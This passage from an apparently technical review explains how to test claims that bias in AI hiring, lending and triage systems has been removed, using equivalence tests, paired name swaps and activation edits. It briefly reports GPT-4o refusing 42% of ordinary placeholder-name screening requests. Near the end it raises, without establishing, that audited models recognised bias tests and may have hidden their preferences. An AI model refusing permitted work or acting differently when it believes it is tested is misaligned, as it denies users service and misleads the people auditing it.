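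They applied this to models trained to satisfy parity metrics on 14 standard datasets, all of which had at least one of these problems. Small errors were often enough to make the metric uninformative. For a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult data, allowing up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people raised the upper bound to the largest value the metric can take. For example, if a file of 1,000 people includes 40 women with a good outcome, 50 wrong labels could affect all of them, and the women's true positive rate could then be almost anything. Demographic parity, which doesn't use outcomes, was the least affected.

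These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places. Analysts can narrow the intervals by adding assumptions, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few as possible, so that readers can see which later assumption produced the conclusion.

Later studies that allowed for hidden confounders differed in how firm their conclusions were. Using the COMPAS data, Rho and colleagues could conclude only that being under 30 directly raised the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 points. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reported a firmer result from an audit that considered a range of confounding strengths. Even at the strongest, the lower bound on the measured harm was about 0.21, well above the compliance threshold of 0.05. The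 verdict of non-compliance therefore holds for any hidden confounder within that range, though a defendant could still argue that the range was too narrow or the causal diagram was wrong.

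## What must be shown before an effect can be called neutralised

A vendor who claims that its mitigation neutralised an effect has to show that the remaining effect is too small to matter, whereas an auditor who alleges discrimination has to show that the effect is too large. A test that finds no disparity is not enough to support the vendor's claim. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, gives three possible reasons for a clean result, which all look the same in the printed output: there is no disparity, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal a disparity.

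### Which effect, and measured where

A claim to have removed bias must name the attribute, such as gender or race. Otherwise it is too vague to check, because a mitigation can reduce bias for one attribute and increase it for another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the edits to a language model that worked best for gender and race reduced those biases by 6–34% but increased education-related bias by 75.5%.

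Anyone who claims that an effect has been neutralised must also specify which causal paths from the attribute the claim covers. The two-job firm could truthfully report that its mitigation had removed the total effect of group membership, even though the mitigation had created a direct effect.

Finally, anyone who claims to have neutralised an effect must specify whether it is an effect on a score, a decision or an outcome. A bank might remove the effect of race from its credit score while its loan officers still override the score more often for one group.

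### An effect that existed beforehand

Suppose a vendor adds "ignore race" to a prompt, runs a name-swap test and finds that changing the name has almost no effect. If changing the name had no effect without the instruction either, the instruction achieved nothing. This could easily happen with the five current models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited, because they found no significant demographic difference in those models to begin with.

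The vendor therefore needs an estimate of τ₀, the effect without the mitigation, from the same test. It should also not reuse the result that first led it to suspect a problem. If a vendor tests 20 attributes that have no effect, with 1,000 applications per group and a 50% selection rate, the largest of the 20 estimates will typically be 4 or 5 points by chance. A second test of that attribute will probably give a much smaller estimate, whatever the vendor did in between.

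### The change needs its own interval

With 1,000 independent applications per group and a 50% selection rate, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 2.24 points,

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 4.4 points.

Suppose the estimated effect is 5 points before the mitigation and 4 points after it. The first interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4 and excludes zero. The second runs from −0.4 to 8.4 and includes it. The vendor announces that a significant bias is no longer significant, but the estimate has fallen by only 1 point. If the two tests used separate applications, the change can be tested with a formula that *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022) gives for comparing two versions of a system:

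z = (τ̂₀ − τ̂₁) / √(SE₀² + SE₁²) = 1 / 3.16 = 0.32.

The test statistic is far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The interval for the change runs from −5.2 to 7.2 points, so the mitigation may have removed the effect or made it worse.

This mistake is common, and *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is devoted to it. It can occur even when the p-values are far from the 5% threshold. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. If they come from two identical experiments, the estimates differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

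To rule out that the effect has only changed direction, a vendor with a positive τ₀ has to show that both τ₀ − τ₁ and τ₀ + τ₁ are positive. If the effect goes from τ₀ = +3 points to τ₁ = −3, the difference is 6 but the sum is zero, so the second condition fails.

### Testing that an effect is small

A conventional test assumes that there is no effect until the data contradict this. A vendor that wants to pass therefore has a reason to collect as little data as possible. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reverse the burden of proof with equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines work alike. The starting assumption is that the effect is at least as large as the margin:

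H₀: |τ₁| ≥ δ, against H₁: |τ₁| < δ.

The vendor has to reject two possibilities, that the effect is δ or more and that it is −δ or less, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −δ and δ. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass if the interval lies inside the margin, fail if it lies entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise. With a margin of 2 points, the two kinds of test can disagree:

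| 90% interval for the effect, in points | Conventional test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 1.5 | No significant effect | Pass |
| −3.4 to 4.0 | No significant effect | Insufficient information |
| 0.2 to 1.6 | Significant effect | Pass |
| 2.8 to 5.2 | Significant effect | Fail |

The vendor must set the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise it could make the result in the second row pass by deciding afterwards that 4.1 points is negligible.

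Huang and Hooker take margins from existing rules, such as a 5% price difference in a draft Colorado regulation and the four-fifths ratio used in employment. These margins need care because the gap that the four-fifths ratio allows depends on the selection rate. If an employer selects 50% of one group, the ratio would let it select 40% of the other, and few people would call a 10-point effect neutralised. At a selection rate of 5%, the ratio allows a gap of only 1 point.

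Huang and Hooker tried the method on premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. All 34 insurers failed. Premiums were $34–158 a year higher in mostly non-White areas than in White areas of comparable risk. They treat this result as an illustration, because the data describe areas rather than customers and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

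Some tests that include a tolerance still put the burden of proof on whoever alleges a violation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts by assuming that the disparity is within tolerance and looks for evidence that it isn't. This suits a regulator trying to prove a violation, but failing to find enough evidence of one does not show that a vendor complies.

### How many applications it takes

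With 1,000 applications per group, the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 3.7 points. The vendor can't pass with a margin of 2 points even if its estimate is exactly zero. If the true effect is zero, the number needed per group for an 80% chance of passing is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

where p is the selection rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% tests. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of missing a pass, split equally between the two ends of the margin. At a 50% selection rate, the formula gives:

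| Margin, in points | Applications per group |
|---|---|
| ±5 | 1,700 |
| ±2 | 10,700 |
| ±1 | 43,000 |
| ±0.5 | 171,000 |

These are the most favourable cases. If the true effect is half a point, showing that it lies within 1 point takes about 124,000 applications per group.

Huang and Hooker's planning formula gives smaller sample sizes because it is based on only one end of the margin. For a true effect of zero and a margin of 1 point, it gives about 31,000 per group, but a study of that size would have a 60% chance of passing rather than 80%.

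### Using the same application twice

Pairing makes these numbers much more manageable. If a tester submits each application under both names, differences between applicants cancel out, and the only pairs that add noise are those in which the decision changes. Let q be the share of such pairs. When the true effect is zero, the number of pairs needed is

n = q × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ².

In the name-swap test of GPT-3.5-turbo described earlier, the decision changed in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, so q was 5.8%. At that rate, testing against a margin of 1 point requires about 5,000 applications, each submitted twice, instead of 43,000 per group.

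To measure how much a mitigation changes the effect of a name, the tester can run each application four times, under both names, with and without the mitigation. For each application, the tester subtracts the name's effect with the mitigation from its effect without it, then averages these differences across applications. The standard error should be calculated from the spread of the differences, because the formula for separate samples would usually make it too large.

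Huang and Hooker found a similar error in tests for proxy discrimination. These compare two regressions on the same prices, one with race and one without, to see whether race changes the estimated influence of another variable. Treating the two regressions as independent flagged none of the 34 insurers. The corrected formula found a significant shift for all 34, and for 16 of them the shift was also large enough to matter. (Elsewhere the paper says that the correction changed the result for 17 insurers, so the exact count is unclear.)

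Pairing does not establish that a result will hold for other applications or other trained models. Submitting one application under 100 names gives a precise result for that application, but the sample still contains only one application. Roy and colleagues found that, on their synthetic patient data, setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, while recalibrating each group's scores reduced it in only 19. A developer who tried recalibration once would have had about a 40% chance of reducing the gap.

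### How a recent claim measures up

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) make an unusually well-documented claim to have removed unwanted effects. Their tool has language models write fictional profiles, such as job applicants for testing an employment service, in which sex and race have no unwanted effects on traits like salary. When they removed all direct, indirect and spurious effects, the average gap between groups in the last trait of each causal chain fell from 6.6 points to 0.5. All 20 of their 95% intervals for the gap included zero.

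They name the effects and report their size beforehand. They also show that the remaining direct, indirect and spurious effects are each small, averaging 0.4 points or less for those traits, so the small gap doesn't come from large effects that cancel out. But they set no equivalence margin, and an interval that includes zero is not an equivalence test. Each dataset had 8,192 records. If that many profiles are split evenly between two groups and half of them have the trait, the 90% interval is about ±1.8 points. An equivalence test with this many profiles could support a claim that the effect is within 3 points, but not within 1. They also used a single random seed, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

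The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the tool draws each person's traits from survey data it has already adjusted, then prompts the model to write a story around them. The model mainly has to copy the traits correctly, which it did at least about 99% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence about which traits the model would have chosen by itself, or whether it describes men and women with the same salary in the same way.

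### An average of zero

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as they did at the startup that favoured young men and older women. Suppose a hiring model favours White names by 20 points for sales jobs and Black names by 20 points for warehouse jobs, and the two kinds of job are equally common. Its average effect is zero, so it would probably pass a large equivalence test on that average.

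Effects this large are easy to detect once someone looks for them, because 500 applications per group in each kind of job give 95% intervals of about ±6.2 points. Showing that both effects are negligible, with a margin of 1 point, takes far more data. Each kind of job needs 43,000 applications per group, or 86,000 per group across both. For an 80% chance that both pass, that total rises to about 107,000. The vendor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if it requires every subgroup to pass, because one lucky pass is then not enough.

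Some subgroups are too small for any test to show that a system disadvantages them. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four people in a group of four 1 time in 16 by chance, so even that result misses the 5% significance level. If it rejects 80% of applicants, even a group of 13 is too small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and rejection rates, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the region below it a "no-power zone".

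Above the limit, tests improve as the subgroup grows. The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs with five people in the subgroup and 95% with 120. The paper sensibly recommends calling an undetected gap in a small group unresolved and turning to other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how the protected attribute could influence them.

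A paired test doesn't require anyone to guess the right subgroups. In the example with two kinds of job, changing the name must change the decision in at least 20% of applications, even though the average effect is zero. A vendor should therefore report q as well as the average effect. Some changes may be random, so the vendor should also submit the same application twice under the same name and see how often the decision changes.

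### From a score to a decision

Many systems select everyone whose score reaches a threshold. An attribute with no average effect on the score can then have a large effect on the decision. Suppose a model scores the same applications under men's and women's names, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% of applications | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Score of the other 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
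| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share selected | 80% | 20% |

An equivalence test on the average score would pass even though the effect on selection is 60 points. This couldn't happen if changing the name left every application's score unchanged and everyone faced the same threshold, so a claim about the score has to cover more than its average.

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim give an even starker example. A company has been hiring 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. It trains a model whose only input is the applicant's gender, so every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49. If the company then hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires every man and no women, and the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

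They measure this with the margin complement, which is the decision (1 or 0) minus the score:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S.

Here S is the score, t is the threshold, and M is the decision minus the score. M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman, a difference of 98 points. The effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on M, or 2 + 98 = 100 points.

The same calculation applies to each causal path. Suppose the score is 0.1 + 0.02A + 0.5W, where A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and W measures qualifications. W is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.1 to 1.1 among men. With a threshold of 0.5, the direct effect of sex grows from 2 points in the score to 4 in the decision, and the indirect effect through qualifications grows from 5 to 10.

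Thresholds can also shrink an effect. The paper describes W as whether someone has a PhD, but its formulas only work for a continuous measure like the one above. If W were yes-or-no and the weights stayed the same, everyone with a PhD would reach the threshold and nobody else would, so the direct effect on the decision would disappear.

Even if a court accepts an indirect effect as a business necessity, someone has to decide whether the threshold that turns predictions into decisions may enlarge that effect. Plečko and Bareinboim's "weak business necessity" forbids this, while their "strong business necessity" allows it. In the COMPAS data, they found that thresholding contributed noticeably to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. But they accept that the spurious effect on the vendor's predictions matches the spurious effect on recorded reoffending because the difference is not statistically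 significant. An equivalence test would be the right way to support that conclusion.

### Which women benefit

A mitigation can also close the gap between men and women without changing a model's preference for masculine traits. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this in *Social norm bias* (2023), using 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, then trained models to identify each person's occupation. A recruiter might use such a model to find surgeons.

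They then trained another model to predict whether a biography had used "she" or "he", and used its output to measure how feminine the writing was. Among the women in each occupation, they calculated the correlation between this measure and the occupation model's confidence in the right answer. A negative correlation among female surgeons would mean that the occupation model was more confident when their biographies read more like those of male surgeons. They then measured how consistently these correlations rose with the share of women in each occupation. Zero means no pattern, and a result near 1 means that the occupation model is consistently more confident about women whose biographies match the style of whichever gender dominates the occupation.

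One mitigation set separate thresholds for men and women, which reduced the gap in true positive rates to zero. It left the measure of social norm bias unchanged at 0.80 and 0.85 for two simpler kinds of model and 0.46 for BERT, a more advanced language model, because changing a group's threshold does not change the order in which the model ranks that group's members.

Suppose the model recognises 40 of 100 female surgeons and 60 of 100 male ones. A lower threshold for women adds the 20 women ranked next. If the ranking favours masculine writing, these will mostly be the missed women whose writing is most like men's. De-Arteaga makes the same point in UT Austin's announcement, *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases*, saying that such interventions benefit the members of a minority who best fit the majority's norms. The announcement cites female surgeons who used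 the word "empowerment" and were less likely to be identified as surgeons.

Training a model so that an adversary could not detect gender reduced the measure most for the two simpler kinds of model, to 0.41 and 0.55. But it also left larger gaps in true positive rates than any other mitigation tried on them, so a developer who chose by those gaps alone would have rejected it.

Some gendered words are legitimately useful for identifying an occupation, such as "computer" for a software engineer. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without words relevant to each occupation. With separate thresholds, the measure fell to 0.52 and 0.60 for the simpler models and to −0.04 for BERT. They say the trends are similar, but the pattern disappeared for BERT. The correlations also can't show that feminine wording caused the lower confidence, because women who write differently may do different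 work. Rewriting the same biography in two styles would test this, but swapping names would not.

### A checklist for claims of neutralisation

1. Which attribute does the claim cover, and which routes from it to the result?
2. Is the effect on a score, a decision or an outcome?
3. How large was the effect without the mitigation, in the same test?
4. What is the interval for the change, and did the effect shrink or only switch direction?
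5. Who chose the margin, did they choose it before seeing the data, and why is an effect of that size negligible?
6. Does the whole 90% interval lie inside the margin?
7. How many independent applications and training runs does the result rest on?
8. Which subgroups did the developer test, and which were too small to give an answer?
9. How often did changing the attribute change the decision, in either direction?
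10. Which other signs of the attribute, such as writing style, did the test leave unchanged?

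## Whether a mitigation that passes a controlled test holds in realistic use

A name-swap test identifies the effect of a name on a language model's decisions, but only for the prompts and files the tester used. An employer will probably write a different prompt, and may describe the company, limit the number of interviews or ask for a ranking. Any of these could change how the model responds to a name.

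In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a language model write 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, then varied the race and gender of the person described. Telling the model to ignore these characteristics nearly removed the gaps between groups. Another team reported the same result that year for real résumés. Karvonen and Marks adapted both tests for newer models in 2025 and again found gaps close to zero before they made the prompts more realistic.

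### Adding an employer to the prompt

The researchers submitted real résumés from IT workers under different names and pronouns. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly ruled out both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

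The racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 2 percentage points to 11 when the prompt included details about Meta. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

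Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé from "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from military and government work were transferable, but rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker", partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

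The headline figures average over the four instructions and include no comparison prompt without an instruction. They therefore show that the instructions failed to neutralise the effect in these settings, but not whether the instructions reduced it. The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the formula treats the four instructions as independent tests although all four used the same résumés. In the worst case, the true margins would be twice as wide.

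Part of the increase may come from stricter selection. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt but 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the threshold for a name to change the result. If the model's underlying scores are roughly normal, a preference that produces a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points at 40%. The observed gap was 11 points, so the added details probably strengthened the preference as well.

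Gao and colleagues also gave models the employer's name, the job title and the location, but not a description of the company's culture. The largest racial gap they found was 3 points, although Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. So naming an employer is not enough to produce a double-digit racial gap in every model.

### Why the gaps favour Black and female candidates

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's text had caused the preference. They deleted the statements, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

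Alignment training is a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues suggested it but compared only finished models. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) came much closer to isolating its effect in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, which compared ten models before and after it. They stated each candidate's race, gender and disability explicitly instead of using names. Training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across all the trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones.

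These percentages start from a low baseline, because the untrained models barely responded to demographic characteristics or qualifications. Training increased the weight on qualifications by 235–352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates therefore grew by only about 10–50%, and the disability penalty shrank. Alignment training made the models more responsive to almost everything in the profile, including characteristics they should have ignored.

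The direction of the bias can also depend on the job advert. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates, and stated each candidate's race or gender in the prompt. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates, and this effect was large.

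The racial result is more convincing because both versions of each advert had the same job title. In the gender experiment, the titles changed along with the wording, for example from regional director to patient care coordinator. Both results come from models with 3–8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. But a vendor that corrected only for a preference for women and Black candidates could worsen bias at an employer whose adverts trigger the opposite preference.

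### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks doubted that any instruction could cover every prompt an employer might write, so they edited the model's activations instead. For race, they did this in each layer of the model.

1. Run the model on Tamkin's scenarios about White people and about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
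3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average for White people is at 3 along the race direction and the average for Black people is at 1. The midpoint is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves down by 1.4 and one at 0.7 moves up by 1.3, so both end at 2. The researchers did the same for gender. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

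After the edit, the gaps in four models with downloadable weights were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and with company details that those scenarios did not contain. This is good evidence that the edit can carry over to new prompts, which the instructions had failed to do.

The researchers also replaced the names with a subtler signal, membership of an alumni technology network at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the edit greatly reduced this preference too.

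Karvonen and Marks take this as evidence that the models had inferred race from the university. That is plausible, though they acknowledge that a university also signals prestige and region. Morehouse is a men's college, so it also signals gender. Even if an employer removes names, a racial gap can remain.

### What the edit cost

MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows how the edit changed each model's MMLU score and the share of candidates the model accepted with the realistic prompt.

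| Model | Change in MMLU, in points | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge is small except in Gemma-3 12B. The changes in acceptance rates are more concerning. Correcting bias can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's increase of 13.5 points, although Karvonen and Marks say the changes come mainly from that. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to the higher group's rate adds only 6 points to the average. Even if race and gender each had a 12-point effect, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would add 12 points. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general, whereas Mistral became stricter.

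An employer that installed the edit would probably notice that the interview rate had changed and adjust the prompt to restore it. It would then need to test for bias again with the new prompt.

### What a linear edit may miss

The edit moves an activation along one line for each attribute. Earlier work cited by Karvonen and Marks showed that no linear classifier can recover an attribute once the two groups have the same average activation. Karvonen and Marks's formula does not guarantee equal averages, because dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction of the line. For example, if the group averages differ by 2 in each of two components, whose standard deviations are 1 and 2, they still differ by 0.4 in the first component and 0.8 in the second after the edit. Some information about each attribute can also survive if the race and gender directions are not at right angles.

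Information can also remain in nonlinear patterns. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of changing the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B. With activation addition, which adds a fixed vector towards the desired gender, the model preferred words for the new gender in 93% of cases. Yet a newly trained classifier could identify the original gender 99% of the time, up from 78% before the change. The paper's nonlinear method reduced this to 63%, but made it harder to recover the person's profession.

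The rise to 99% probably occurs because activation addition pushes men and women in opposite directions, so the push reveals where each person started. The midpoint edit avoids this because it moves everyone to the same position along the line. Still, a model that favors the right words, or shows a small gap in one test, may retain information about the attribute and use it when the task changes.

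An average gap can also hide new biases when gaps in different occupations cancel out. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods of steering activations reduce the average stereotype gap but often make bias within occupations worse. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés from IT only, which leaves open whether their edit would work equally well for nurses. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can't apply it.

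### Ignoring the name or removing it

An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants can try to reduce bias by changing the model's instructions or the application. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and submitted them to five models under 12 male and 12 female names. Compared with male names, female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

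An instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender changed this effect by −0.02 points (95% interval −0.07 to +0.02). The instruction clearly didn't eliminate the effect, but the interval includes both a reduction of about 40% and a small increase, so the study doesn't show that the instruction made no difference. The researchers tried only one wording.

Removing the name reduced the effect of gender by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost nothing. (The starting figure is lower here because the comparison leaves out GPT-4o, which had the strongest preference for women.) As the researchers point out, this result was guaranteed because the male and female versions were identical without the name. It confirms that the name indicated gender in this experiment, but provides little evidence about applications that contain other signs of gender, such as the photograph normally included in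 a real Japanese résumé.

Scores also vary by chance. The identical versions received matching scores only 83% of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A vendor that counted only completed evaluations would miss these refusals. If they were more common for some kinds of career, the mitigation could create a new disparity.

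Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models from 2024 or earlier were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women. The overall pay gap was below 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap, 11 cents, came from a Mistral model choosing salaries in consulting, with a prompt that told it to be fair and uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Chance has probably inflated that figure, since it was the highest of many comparisons.

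Gerszberg and colleagues conclude that neither the fairness statement nor a request for reasons consistently reduced bias. This is hard to judge from their measure, which is based on one minus the p-value rather than the size of the gender gap. If gender had no effect under either of two prompts, the second would still appear less biased about half the time. The change in hiring rates is easier to interpret. Asking for reasons made the models 15–40% less likely to hire anyone. As with the activation edit, a prompt meant to change the gap also changed how many people were hired.

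### When a name changes the result in no consistent direction

Some employers use a language model to summarise résumés before a person or another model scores them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences about the candidate's experience and a fourth about how well the candidate suited the job. Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences and usually little on the fourth, but occasionally the fourth changed a lot. For the same applicant to a chief executive's job, one version described an "ability to direct staff" and another "staff management", which sounds more like something the applicant had done.

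The researchers then asked two models to score candidates from 1 to 10. When the models read the full résumés, some groups scored slightly higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, these differences almost disappeared, but individual scores became less stable. With Gemma, scores for the same candidate differed by at least 2 points across the eight names in 21% of cases using the summary sentence, compared with 8% using the full résumé. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 14% and 5%.

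The summaries would therefore score better on a parity metric, even though a candidate's result depended more on which version the judge read. Nghiem and colleagues argue that this violates counterfactual fairness. But much of the instability does not come from the names. Of the résumés where a new name produced an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, 72–88% also showed an unusually large change when the researchers kept the name and changed only the random seed.

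The comparison between résumés and summaries has a similar weakness, because the eight résumés differed only in the name, while the eight summaries also differed in wording. Scores for the summaries would probably vary more even if all eight carried the same name. Scoring eight summaries written under one name would show how much of the variation the names caused. It is still sensible for an employer to run the same application twice and send it to a person if the results disagree.

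### Newer models and shorter prompts

The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran provides contrary evidence, since none of its 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, using 12 files each for hiring, lending and triage, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. Their prompts were a few sentences long and included no company details or instruction against bias.

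The equivalence tests are more informative than these null results. The table compares Black names with White ones, and a positive estimate for the ratings favours Black names. The bound is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, which must be inside the margin for the test to pass.

| Test | Estimate | Bound | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating points | +0.047 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Lending, rating points | +0.045 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
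| Triage, rating points | +0.003 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| Hiring, rank positions | +0.008 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

All four pass. For the lending and triage rankings, the audit could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the margin. The hiring ranking passed only after Vohra and Ravikiran saw that the planned sample was inconclusive and collected more data. They disclose this, and they had set the margin before the extra analysis.

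The margins are the sizes of disparities that an earlier study reported when language models allocated charitable aid. Passing therefore means that any effect in these tests is smaller than those disparities, but a vendor would still need to argue that an effect of that size is negligible. The lending estimate favours Black applicants, as do the results of most of the hiring studies. It would be statistically significant if it were the only test (p ≈ 0.003), so there may well be a small preference that is not significant after correction for 36 tests.

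For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2), or about one decision in 600. The interval rules out anything like the 12-point gap for these files and prompts. But there were only 12 hiring files. If a model clearly accepts seven and clearly rejects five, a moderate preference for some names will not change any decision. A test with more borderline candidates would be more demanding.

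Medical results look similar. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale, and nearly all those on 50 clinician-written cases were within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is much weaker, because one of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%.

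### Planting a disparity to test the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to their triage rankings and reran their analysis to check whether their audit could detect them.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed effects are about as small as those two, so the equivalence tests are better evidence for the null results than the planted disparities are.

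Planting a disparity also tests only the analysis. It shows that the statistics would detect a preference expressed in a model's answers, but the prompt might still fail to bring out a preference the model has. Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts also produced almost no gap, but the same models showed large gaps when the prompts were more detailed. A better check of the prompts would be to include a model with a known bias, such as the GPT-3.5-turbo that Gao and colleagues tested, and see whether the audit finds that bias.

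### The order of candidates and the models' awareness of tests

When Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked four candidates, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so listing order mattered about as much as any demographic characteristic, and perhaps more.

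Random ordering spreads this advantage evenly. If an employer always lists candidates alphabetically, an order effect could become a gap between ethnic groups, because their common surnames differ. A name-swap test that scores one application at a time would not detect this gap.

When the models ranked four candidates whose files were identical except for names that signalled race, they gave all four equal ranks every time. Asked afterwards to choose the purpose of the request from a list, they always picked a test of fairness or bias. They may have recognised the test and hidden their preferences, but these results do not establish that.

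But the models also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually described those requests as bias tests too. The instructions allowed ties, and equal ranks are sensible when qualifications are identical. These results can't show whether a model was hiding a preference or had none, so a vendor should not use them as evidence that a mitigation worked.

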